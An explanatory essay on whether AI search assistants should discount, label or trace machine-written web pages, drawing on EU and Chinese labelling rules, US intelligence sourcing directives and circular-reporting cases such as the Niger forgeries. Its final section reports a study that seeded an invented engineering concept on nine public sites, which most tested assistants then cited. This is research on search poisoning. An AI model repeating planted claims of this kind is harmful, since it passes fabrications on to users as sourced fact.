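OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August version as clarifying what assistants should do with false or unsupported premises. Every edition of the Spec is partly a goal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't claim its models already behave this way perfectly, and that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. A search system could therefore favour or bury machine-written pages before the model read anything, even if the model followed the Spec fully.

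The core instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its apps, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and dated September 1, include no rule on how to weigh search results and none on machine-written pages. Under these instructions, Claude should say when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact, and admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. This fits with checking support, although Anthropic may give further instructions with the search tool.

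Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its research agents consistently chose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank well in searches, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs, according to a company account quoted by the software developer Willison. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Such rules are used to judge a page before anyone has checked its claims, as a rule about authorship would be. Anthropic's experience therefore supports judging sources in advance, but it doesn't specifically support judging them by authorship.

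### People who write with AI

A rule against machine-written text also penalizes people who have something to report and use a model to write it down. The stallholder did this when she had a model write an English page from her Vietnamese notes. A retired nurse who can no longer type much because of trouble with her hands might dictate a few points about caring for a relative and have a model turn them into paragraphs. An assistant that discounts machine-written text would give their pages less weight than those of a fluent, able-bodied writer who knows less about the subject.

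Better detectors wouldn't solve this. They might stop flagging prose that second-language writers wrote themselves, but even a perfect detector would flag the stallholder's page, because a model wrote it.

Her case also shows how arbitrary the rule can be. If she publishes her notes in Vietnamese and the assistant translates them for a traveller asking about the market, it gives them full weight because a human wrote the page. If she has a model translate them first and publishes the English version, the assistant discounts the same information.

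An example about fairness in OpenAI's Spec supports the same view. Two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and the assistant should give both the same score. OpenAI's concern there is discrimination between people, and a language model isn't a person whom a discount could wrong. But people with certain disabilities, or with little English, may need a model's help more than others do, so a rule that discounts machine-written text can lose them readers even if it never mentions them.

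Someone who favours a discount can reply that the traveller's interests matter too. If machine-written pages are less reliable on average, ignoring this to be fair to the stallholder gives travellers worse advice. This reply is weaker if the assistant can learn more about her page. A name, an address in Cai Be and a recent photograph of the stall would help distinguish it from a content farm's pages.

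Strict checking could also be unfair to the fruit seller. Her evidence that the market is open is that she sells fruit there, and she may have no official document to link to. An assistant that accepted only claims it could trace to a published record would favour statistics offices and newspapers over people with first-hand knowledge.

### When there is nothing to check against

The main reply to people who want assistants to ignore authorship is that checking takes time and is often impossible.

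Time is the smaller problem. The automated check that Zhang, Huang and colleagues built took about 17 seconds for answers averaging 54 words and 26 seconds for answers averaging 98. At that rate, a page of 1,000 words would take about five minutes, and the 26 pages a typical search returned in Chen and Koudas's data would take about two hours if checked one after another. But an assistant only has to check the claims it will repeat, and it can run several checks at once. Models are also getting faster and cheaper. When time is short, authorship could help the assistant decide which claims to check first.

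Counting supporting pages is fast, but it did no better than chance. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did slightly better by having the model answer each question five times and looking for contradictions. That method scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Often no document exists that an assistant could check a claim against. No official table records whether a café's coffee is good, whether market stallholders take cards, or how a medicine made somebody feel. In other cases a document exists but the assistant can't open it. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research finding that reputable news websites were more likely than websites containing misinformation to block AI companies' crawlers. If so, an assistant may have the most trouble opening the pages that would be most useful for checking claims.

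In these cases the assistant is back in the first row of the table, where authorship makes the most difference. Authorship matters even more directly for first-hand reports, because checking their support includes checking who wrote them. If a page describes a visit to the market last week, the support for its claims is that somebody went. If a model wrote the page without notes from a person who went, the visit never happened.

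## The case for disclosing authorship and leaving the weight to the reader

If an assistant can't find out whether anybody visited the market, it can still tell the traveller that the page looks machine-written and let them decide what to do. People who favour disclosure want assistants to keep using machine-written pages, say which ones they are, and let each reader judge how much they count. Allaham and Diakopoulos support part of this position. They want developers to be more open about the types of sources behind an answer, and they cite research on demand for labels from people who would rather avoid AI-generated content.

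### What the reader may know

Readers differ in how sure they need to be, but that alone is no reason to disclose authorship, because each of them can decide from a probability. If an assistant says there is a 75% chance that a market is open, a traveller staying next door might need only 60% and go, while one facing a three-hour bus ride might want 90% and stay away.

A bare percentage is much less useful than a named source to a reader who knows that source. In the earlier invented example, machine-written pages were right 75% of the time on average, but 90% of the time if somebody had checked them. Suppose a tour guide knows that the owner of one travel site phones every market before publishing. If the assistant tells her only that a market is 75% likely to be open, she doesn't know that the figure comes from that site. She could correct it to 90% if the assistant named the page and said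 that it appears to be machine-written.

Some readers also care about authorship for its own sake. A student whose university forbids citing AI-generated text needs to know whether AI wrote a page, however accurate it is. So does a linguist collecting examples of human writing. Someone who holds the assurance view wants to know whether anybody has given their word that the market is open, which can't be determined from a percentage.

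The assistant may also be wrong about how reliable machine-written pages are. Its estimate might come from older models or a different subject. If it assumes these pages are 75% reliable when the true figure is 90%, a silent discount passes the same mistake to everyone who asks, and nobody can spot it because the answer never mentions the reason. With disclosure, readers who know the subject can at least ignore the warning. Better models will also make the assistant's estimate out of date, but they won't change the fact that a model wrote a particular page.

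Finally, a site's owner can contest a label, which she can't do if an assistant silently discounts her page. If an assistant cites the stallholder's page as "probably AI-generated", she can object, but by then the assistant has told her customers something that may be false. A wrong label damages her name more than a silent discount would, so a company that labels other people's pages needs to let the owners request a review, as Kagi does for its flags.

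### The answer already has a weight

An assistant can't leave the weight entirely to the reader, because the way it words an answer already gives the source more or less weight. "The market is open", with a small mark beside the link, gives the page full weight, while "The market may be open" gives it less. The system has also made many choices before that point, since it retrieves far more pages than it cites.

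Leaving the judgement to readers can also be unkind. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together probably doesn't know how often models get such things wrong. The assistant is better able to estimate that, but if it only labels a source as machine-written, the reader has to make the estimate instead.

The more defensible version of the position incorporates both points. The assistant forms its own view, states it, and shows enough of the basis for a reader to revise it. This version no longer requires the assistant to be neutral, but it keeps the parts of the argument about the tour guide, the student and the stallholder.

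### How US intelligence analysts describe their sources

US intelligence agencies have worked out rules for this in some detail. Their analysts write for officials who have no time to repeat the research but have to act on it. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, usually called Intelligence Community Directive 206, dates from January 2015. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) One of its purposes is to help readers make "an informed assessment of the quality and scope of sources". It sets out three main tools:

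- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on it. The note gives the originator, title, date and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. It should point to the most original source that has the information in a usable form.
- A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source more or less credible. It can cover the source's access to the facts, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception.
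- A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should explain the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, which sources matter most to the main judgements, and which ones corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements without requiring them, and considers them more important as the number of sources grows.

An assistant's link does roughly the job of the endnote, but an ordinary list of links doesn't do the job of the other two. An analyst writing about Cai Be under these rules might write, "According to a travel site that names no author and appears to be AI-generated, the market is open." The directive calls for the description in the sentence itself whenever the text uses a phrase like "according to".

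If assistants followed other parts of the directive, they could not use a sentence from a machine-written page without linking to it, because every judgement that depends on a source needs a citation. They would not have to list all 26 pages from a typical search, since ODNI wants analysts to avoid "exhaustive source listings" and forbids them from adding background references just to show how much they read. If a cited web page might change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. A similar archive would help the stallholder, who might otherwise have to argue about a version of her page that no longer exists.

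Under the directive, analysts reach judgements and state how confident they are, rather than leaving the reader to decide how much weight the sources deserve. The sourcing lets the reader see why. Machine authorship could be one entry in a descriptor, alongside things like age and expertise. An analyst who wrote only "AI-generated" would leave out most of what the reader needs.

An assistant can copy this only so far. Intelligence analysts have trained readers and, usually, time. When a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, they can send the report first and reissue it with the sources within 30 days, but a traveller at a bus stop can't wait that long. The system also wasn't built for the public. Agencies remove the sourcing from any version meant for public release, presumably for secrecy. That reason doesn't apply to links to travel sites, but the practice means that the directive has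 mostly served professionals.

### Citing AI tools and naming the original source

In December 2024, ODNI added rules for open sources and AI in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01. Federal News Network reports that the standard is unclassified and replaced a 2017 version that was not public. In it, ODNI also asks agencies to limit how much "unevaluated" open-source data they share.

Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for open-source intelligence analysts, explains new rules that require them to cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust the result. A generative model's version and prompt matter because changing either can change the summary it produces. For a system that recognises objects in satellite images, the analyst should record details such as its accuracy and confidence threshold. Pangea Research compares this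 to describing a human source, with the training data corresponding to what the person had access to and the accuracy rate to their record. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, similarly describes citing an AI system's answers or scores together with "how they were determined".

These rules work best when the analyst ran the tool. An analyst who asks an assistant about Vietnamese markets can write down its name, its version and the question. But the assistant has no record of which model wrote the travel page it found, what the prompt was, or whether the stallholder supplied the facts. It can follow the same principle and describe whatever information it has about a source, but for most machine-written pages it will have little.

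The standard's rule on repackaged data is easier to apply to machine-written sources. Many companies collect and sell social media posts, news or public records. According to Pangea Research, if a provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what has been changed. A background-check website, for example, may get its information from court records. If the citation names only the website, the reader cannot tell whether the records are complete or current.

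An assistant that cites a Grokipedia article based on Wikipedia could follow the same rule by saying that the article is AI-generated and adapted from a Wikipedia entry. It could also open the entry and, if the fact is there, cite the entry instead, which leaves less need to mention Grokipedia. If a page gives no source and the assistant can't find one, that is also worth telling the reader, and may be more useful than saying who wrote the page.

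### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act creates two duties that affect machine-written text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that these duties fall on different people and have different exceptions.

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI systems have had to mark the output in a form that software can read and make available a way of detecting the mark. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026, under amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* says this was the only extension the Omnibus gave under Article 50, although people have described the Omnibus as a general delay to the AI Act. The duty doesn't cover standard editing help, such as fixing grammar, or changes that leave the substance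 of a text alone. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, though the Commission recommends adding one where feasible. Most machine-written pages now on the web are older than that.

By 31 July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the EU's transparency rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic and several other providers have chosen to mark text with watermarks, which are statistical patterns in word choice that readers can't see.

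The second duty applies to anyone who uses a model to produce text and publishes it to inform the public on "matters of public interest". They must include a notice, visible to readers, that the text is AI-generated. Public interest covers many subjects, including politics, public health and consumer safety. It probably doesn't cover a market's opening hours, so the page about Cai Be would need no visible label. People who publish purely as a hobby are also exempt.

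The most important exception is for text that has had human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the review must be substantive, and the exception no longer applies if a model materially changes the text after the editor signs off.

Because of this exception, a model may have written an unlabelled health article even if every publisher obeys the law, as long as an editor took responsibility for it. An assistant that presented all unlabelled articles as human-written would be wrong about the machine-written ones. A model's invisible watermark may well survive in an article that an editor checked, so an assistant that turned every watermark into a visible warning would restore a label that the law lets the publisher leave off. If what matters is whether somebody takes responsibility for a text,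 the publisher's duty under Article 50 is closer to the right test than the watermark is.

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require an assistant to tell users that a page it cites is machine-written. The assistant's provider must make clear that users are dealing with an AI system and must mark the answer itself, but that mark is the same whether or not the sources were human-written. The Commission strongly encourages businesses that only pass on other people's content, such as online platforms, to preserve existing marks and labels, but the Act doesn't require them to. An assistant that writes a summary may not belong to that group, because it produces new text.

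One line in the guidelines, about AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings, comes closer. The Commission writes that agents should identify themselves as AI to the person instructing them at key steps, including when an agent "relies upon outputs generated by other AI systems". Read literally, this means the agent has to repeat that it is an AI but doesn't have to mention its sources. But there would be little point in repeating this at that moment unless the user also learned why. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

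China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require more of distributors. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of generated text and hidden ones to a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must then check for these labels and tell readers which of three grades applies: AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and suspected to be AI-generated if the platform finds other traces. These duties suit platforms where people post content. The measures don't specifically address an assistant that summarises a page from elsewhere, but the three grades would be a sensible starting point for one.

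From August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of large generative systems to label images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms, from January 2027, to show users any standard provenance data attached to the content they distribute. Large platforms include stand-alone search engines, but it is unclear whether they include assistants, and few text pages have such data. So none of these laws clearly requires an assistant to pass on a machine-written page's label.

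### Two hundred pages without a label

An assistant could pass on publishers' labels, but there seem to be hardly any. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages for their May 2026 audit and found no statement of AI use on any of them.

Finding none in 200 means the true share of flagged pages with a disclosure statement is probably below 1.5%, though it may not be zero. If it were 1.5%, a random sample of 200 would include no such pages only about 5% of the time. The share could be slightly higher among pages that really are machine-written, because Pangram may have flagged some human-written pages by mistake, and those had nothing to disclose.

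At these rates, a missing label is almost no evidence that a person wrote the page. Suppose that 16% of the pages an assistant cites are machine-written and that 1.5% of those have a label. If the assistant sets the labelled pages aside, 15.8% of the rest are still machine-written. An assistant that warned readers only about labelled pages would single out the few publishers who had been honest, which would give publishers a good reason not to label anything.

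The audit came out before the EU's duties began, so labels may have become more common since. Publishers may also disclose AI use somewhere other than the article page. Factually.co does so on its homepage, so an assistant that read only the cited article could miss it. Checking a site's homepage and "about" page would be an easy improvement.

Disclosure would be easier still if publishers declared AI use in a form that software could read. A draft at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, proposes an "AI-Disclosure" header, a line that a web server would send with each page. The header is meant to be advisory, so it would depend on the publisher's honesty, and it isn't designed to show which paragraphs a model wrote. Until something like this is common, an assistant that discloses authorship will mostly have to rely on its own guesses.

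### How an assistant could word it

The simplest disclosure is a label beside the link, such as "AI-generated". It takes up almost no room, and a reader can take in several at a glance. But it doesn't show the detection cut-off the assistant used. It also makes unlabelled pages look human-written, including machine-written ones that a detector missed. Adding a label such as "origin unknown" would be more accurate, but most links would then have it and readers would probably stop noticing it.

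A sentence in the answer can also connect the warning to a particular claim, give the reason for it and suggest what to do. But ChatGPT cited nearly 15 pages per answer in the audit, and a sentence about each would be too much for someone who only asked when a market opens. Directive 206 has a reasonable rule, which is to describe the qualities of a source that bear on a specific judgement. The assistant should therefore include a sentence about a machine-written page if the answer would change without that page. If it has already confirmed the figure in a census table, it can just cite the table.

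"80% AI" is very easy to misread, though it looks more precise than "probably AI". It could mean an 80% chance that a model wrote the page, or that a model wrote 80% of the words, and a hurried reader might think the page is 80% likely to be wrong. Detectors also report different kinds of numbers. Pangram puts a text in a category and gives its confidence from 0 to 1, whereas GPTZero divides 100% between AI, human and mixed. The chance that a model wrote a page also depends on how common machine-written pages are, so it can differ from the detector's score. For most readers, words like "probably" are safer, with the number available to anyone who clicks for it.

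For long answers, the assistant could summarise its sources in a sentence or two, as intelligence analysts do. In reply to a question about a medicine, it might write: "The dosage comes from two hospital websites. Three of the other eight pages appear to be AI-generated and add nothing that the hospitals don't cover." This shows the reader whether the machine-written pages matter, which labels on three of ten links can't do. But a summary can easily become too vague. "Some sources may be AI-generated" would be true of almost any answer and wouldn't help the reader decide whether to take the medicine.

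These forms work better together. ODNI likewise tells analysts to use a combination. An assistant could put marks on links where it has good evidence, add a sentence when a claim depends on a machine-written page, and end a long answer with a summary. It should also keep apart what a publisher has stated and what the assistant has only inferred. When the publisher has stated it, the wording can be direct:

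> A travel guide lists the Cai Be market as open every morning. The site says it uses AI to write its guides and doesn't mention human checks. I found no notice from the market itself, so it's worth checking with a local hotel or tour operator before you go.

The reader can check the statement about AI on the site, and the advice would be sensible even if the guide turned out to be right. If the only evidence is a detector's rating, the assistant has to be more careful:

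> One travel page lists the Cai Be market as open, but I couldn't confirm it. A detector flagged the page's text, so it may be AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. I've already taken this into account in treating the listing as unconfirmed.

The last sentence is meant to stop the reader from discounting the page a second time for the same reason. The second version puts the missing confirmation first because that would be a problem whoever wrote the page. If the detector is wrong and the stallholder wrote every word herself, the traveller still gets good advice, and the stallholder has a specific claim to dispute. How people react to such a notice is a separate question, since some may distrust an accurate page simply because the notice mentions AI.

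## The case for discounting copies: circular reporting in intelligence and journalism

If only one page lists the Cai Be market as open, an assistant can warn the traveller that it found no confirmation. If four pages do, the assistant may treat them as confirming one another, even if they all copied the same source. People who want assistants to discount copies worry most about the second case. They think an assistant should work out how many separate sources lie behind a claim and count each once, whether people or machines wrote the pages that repeat it.

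### One root, four pages

Suppose a guidebook writer visited Cai Be in 2018 and wrote that the market opened every morning. Four web pages now carry that information, and it reached them like this:

- guidebook → a hotel's blog
- guidebook → a travel agency's page
- hotel's blog → a machine-written itinerary
- travel agency's page → a machine-written list of floating markets

The assistant finds four pages on four websites that agree, but only one person went to the market. Her guidebook is the root source, from which the other reports derive. Circular reporting, or false confirmation, occurs when one root source looks like several independent sources because others have repeated it.

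Counting copies as independent sources can make an assistant much too confident. Suppose the guidebook is right 90% of the time, the pages copied it faithfully, and the assistant started at 50%. It should then be 90% confident that the market is open. If it treats the pages as four independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, the odds become 6,561 to one, or 99.98%. Treating the two machine-written pages as only 75% accurate, as in earlier examples, hardly helps, because the odds are still 729 to one, or 99.9%. Because the market closed after the guidebook writer's visit, all four pages are wrong.

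This is the strongest argument for looking at copying before authorship. Discounting machine-written pages leaves most of the false confidence in place, and it also discounts the stallholder's page, which is machine-written but reports what she sees every morning. An assistant that discounted copies would count her page as a second independent source. It would also discount the pages from the hotel and the travel agency, which copied without using a model.

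### The uranium from Niger

Official inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war describe how one set of forged documents came to look like a body of evidence.

In October 2001 the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs its human sources, reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. It sent out a second report with more details in February 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The WMD Commission (2005), in its *Case Study* on Iraq, counted three such reports, all from one foreign intelligence service. One of them offered the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. (President George W. Bush had appointed the commission to find out why the agencies were so wrong about Iraq's weapons.)

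The claim then spread through US government documents:

- In March 2002, the CIA reported on a trip to Niger by a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson. A former prime minister had told him that he knew of no such contract, but also that he had understood an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to be interested in uranium. Most analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* (2004). The State Department's analysts thought it supported their own doubts.
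- In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, included the claim about Niger. It relied mainly on the same three reports.
- In January 2003, CIA analysts cited "fragmentary reporting" about uranium from Africa in a paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They didn't mention that anyone had questioned the documents behind it.

An Italian journalist had given those documents to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. Anyone who already knew of the three reports could have taken the documents as confirmation. The CIA eventually concluded that the reports had come from the forgeries.

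The forgeries were poor. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as fakes as soon as it saw copies. Its head told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they were fake, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. By then the US government had held the documents for five months.

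In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush attributed the claim about African uranium to the British government, which had published it the previous September. Britain's own inquiry, the Butler Review of 2004, concluded that the British statement rested on other intelligence and was well founded. If that is right, the British claim had its own source and wasn't another copy. Outsiders often can't tell whether two reports that agree share a source.

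### The informant called Curveball

The second case began with an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The service passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but refused to let American officials question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency's human intelligence branch sent out almost 100 reports that all came from him.

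The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had said something similar, but each had supplied only one report. The agencies had already identified one of them as a fabricator, and another retracted his story after the war. The WMD Commission concluded that the estimate's wording made the evidence look broader than it was. It noticed the same effect in the president's daily briefing, where a "drumbeat" of reports on one topic felt like confirmation even if they all came from the same source.

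Analysts defended Curveball partly because other evidence matched what he had said about certain sites. A CIA officer who doubted him objected that this showed only that he had been to those places, and that he could have learned some of what he knew from public material. An informant's agreement with a newspaper he may have read is poor evidence that he has inside knowledge.

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council. Both major US inquiries found that he relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

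Curveball's case differs from true circular reporting because he supplied the reports himself, so nobody had to copy them. He was also lying. If the agencies had counted his 100 reports as one source, policymakers would have seen how little evidence there was, but this would not have exposed the lie. That required checking his claims against other evidence. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile units supposedly used, and travel records later showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of an accident he claimed to have witnessed.

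An assistant faces the same two problems. If it traces four pages to one guidebook, it should count the guidebook once. It still has to find out whether the guidebook is right, which requires the kind of checking recommended by people who think it should ignore authorship.

### Burn notices and recalls

An intelligence agency that decides a source is unreliable can issue a burn notice, an official statement telling other agencies to disregard that source. A recall withdraws particular reports. Before the Iraq war, a burn notice was issued for a fabricator, but the fabricator's report was not recalled and stayed in use.

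One of the three people who seemed to support Curveball was a source associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence branch sent a notice that he was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that the report was his, which wasn't always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech, but he didn't realise that the information came from that source.

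The branch has since begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. But when the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still had no system for tracking which finished papers had used which sources, so they couldn't easily find everything a bad report had affected. Corrections were also slow. The agencies recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that, as of July 2004, neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had published a correction of its Niger assessments outside the agency.

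News agencies have something similar called a kill notice, an instruction to clients to stop using an item. Several agencies issued one in March 2024 for an edited photograph of the Princess of Wales. But a kill notice goes to clients, so a website that copied the item from one of them may never receive it.

Most web pages have no recall system. If the guidebook's publisher corrects the entry on Cai Be, the four copies remain, and an assistant that counts pages will find four with the old version and one with the new. An assistant that recorded where each page's claim came from could stop relying on all four copies at once.

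### How a raccoon's relative became an aardvark

In the Niger case, the claim mostly travelled in one direction. On the web, a claim can also return to where it started, with a respectable citation added along the way.

In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had invented. On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Metro* used the name, or something close to it, in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Wikipedia article later cited the *Telegraph* as evidence for the nickname, as Eric Randall recounted in the *New Yorker* in 2014. Books from two university presses also repeated it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this loop "citogenesis" in a 2011 comic strip.

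A reader who checked the footnote would have found the same claim in a national newspaper. The sourcing was recognizable as circular only because Wikipedia's public edit history showed that the name had been in the article two years before the newspaper story. Few other websites keep a public record of every edit, and many pages don't show when they were written.

Enough repetition can make a claim about a nickname true, because people may start using the name, as they did with "Brazilian aardvark", but repeating that a market is open doesn't affect whether it is.

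### The second source

Reporters have a long-standing rule that before publishing a disputed claim, they should try to confirm it with a second, independent source, meaning one that didn't learn it from the first. If a council official says that a bridge is unsafe, the engineer who inspected the bridge can confirm it, but a press officer who heard it from the official can't.

Newsrooms apply the rule with judgment, considering how each source knows the information. A reporter may rely on one source with first-hand knowledge and a supporting document, but distrust five people who are all repeating office gossip.

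Reporters can break the rule unintentionally when they rely on wire stories and press releases. A news agency such as the Associated Press sends a story to its clients, and hundreds of sites may publish it, some with their own headlines and a few sentences changed. If the agency made a mistake, they all repeat it. These copies are fairly easy to recognise because most sites credit the agency, but a newspaper can rewrite a press release without mentioning it. The four newspapers that mentioned the aardvark on the same day were all reporting on the same survey of exotic animals. Another reporter looking for confirmation would have found four national newspapers in agreement, although they were probably working from the same announcement.

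An assistant that searches the web is like that fifth reporter, except that it usually can't phone anyone. It can follow links, compare dates and look for matching sentences. The aim is to reach the original source, as intelligence analysts are meant to under Directive 206.

### Do followers add any evidence?

So far the argument has assumed that a copy adds nothing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended that assumption in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he considered how a novice should choose between experts who disagree and whether it helps to count the people on each side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers give the novice no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone does.

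Goldman put this in terms of probability. Let R mean that the root source makes a claim, F that a follower repeats it, and T that the claim is true. Someone who already knows R learns something from F only if

P(F | R, T) > P(F | R, not T).

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to repeat the original source's claim when it is true than when it is false. The guru's followers repeat everything the guru says, so both probabilities are 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

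Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who depend on someone else's word needn't do so blindly. They may have chosen whom to trust for a good track record, and they may stay alert for reasons to doubt what they hear. When such a person agrees with the original source, that agreement adds some evidence, even though the person has no other source.

Goldman's condition allows for this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how common blind followers are. Suppose a travel editor who reads the guidebook passes on 90% of its true claims but only 60% of its false ones, because some of the false ones look odd to her. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If the guidebook alone justifies 90% confidence, her agreement raises that to 93%. A report from an independent visit that was right 90% of the time would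 raise it to 99%.

A copy should therefore often get some weight, but far less than a new source. A content farm whose software rewrites every page it collects is much like the followers of Goldman's guru. A newspaper that phones the market before repeating the guidebook's claim is no longer just copying. Cases in between are harder to weigh because the assistant sees only the pages that repeated the claim. If forty other editors read the guidebook and dropped the entry on Cai Be because it looked out of date, their judgement wouldn't appear in the search results.

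### Catching copies by their mistakes

An assistant has to find copies before it can discount them. Matching sentences will catch a copy with little rewording, but a model can reword a page completely in seconds. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava described a method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that compares facts instead of wording. It is based on the idea that an unusual mistake shared by two pages probably did not arise independently.

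Teachers suspect copying when two pupils hand in the same wrong answer, and dictionary publishers have set traps based on the same reasoning. The 2001 edition of the *New Oxford American Dictionary* included an invented word, "esquivalience", so that its publisher could recognise anyone who copied its entries.

Suppose two pages each list the founding years of the same ten markets. Each page has a 10% chance of getting a year wrong, and each market has ten equally likely wrong years. If the pages are independent, the chance that both give the right year for a particular market is 81%. The chance that both give the same wrong year is 0.1%, because both must be wrong (1%) and their wrong years must match (one in ten). If one page instead copied 80% of its entries from the other, the chance that both are right rises only to 88%, but the chance that they share a mistake rises to 8%.

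So each correct year they share makes copying about 1.09 times as likely relative to independence, while each shared mistake makes it about 80 times as likely. A disagreement points the other way and divides the odds of copying by five. If the assistant starts with a 10% suspicion that one page copied the other, it should end up here:

| What the two pages say about ten markets | Chance that one copied the other |
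|---|---|
| Ten correct years in common | 21% |
| Nine correct in common, different years for the tenth | 5% |
| Nine correct in common, one shared mistake | 95% |
| Eight correct in common, two shared mistakes | 99.9% |

Two accurate pages will agree on nearly everything whether or not they have ever seen each other, so their agreement reveals little about copying.

The method then gives a suspected copy only part of a vote. If there is a 95% chance that the second page copied from the first, and it would have copied 80% of its entries, it counts for 0.24 of a vote (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). Together, the two pages count for 1.24 votes instead of 2.

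The assistant also has to know which entries are mistakes, but it doesn't at the start. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava deal with this using a program that estimates the true values from a vote, uses them to work out who probably copied whom, and gives the copiers' votes less weight. It then repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

Their method suits tables of facts with many entries per source. A travel page that makes one claim about Cai Be provides almost no data, so an assistant would have to compare other pages from the same two websites. The calculation also assumes that independent mistakes rarely coincide. That assumption fails when a wrong answer is a popular misconception, and it may fail for machine-written pages if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

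### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues tested how easily a single root could get into assistants' answers by inventing one (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They made up an engineering method, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, that supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, and credited it to a research institute that doesn't exist. The name and the oddly exact figure worked like the dictionary's false word, because an assistant that repeated them could have got them only from the researchers' posts.

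They drafted the posts with ChatGPT, edited them by hand, and published one on each of nine sites that assistants often cite and that accept posts from ordinary users, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. Then they asked ten assistants questions about the protocol every day.

Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants tested had cited at least one of the posts. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a report for Search Engine Journal, pointed out that four of the eight serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. The other six assistants were Chinese, and two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen, never cited the protocol.

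The same experiment included two other topics, and these mostly failed. One was an opinion, that AI will replace junior programmers within five years, with invented statistics to support it. The other was an invented split keyboard. Only three assistants cited each of them:

| Topic | Assistants that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
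| Opinion on programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the assistants that cited a post on that topic, from the day they first did so. Across all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. These figures better reflect an ordinary user's exposure but are probably still too high, since hardly anyone would ask about a protocol they had never heard of.

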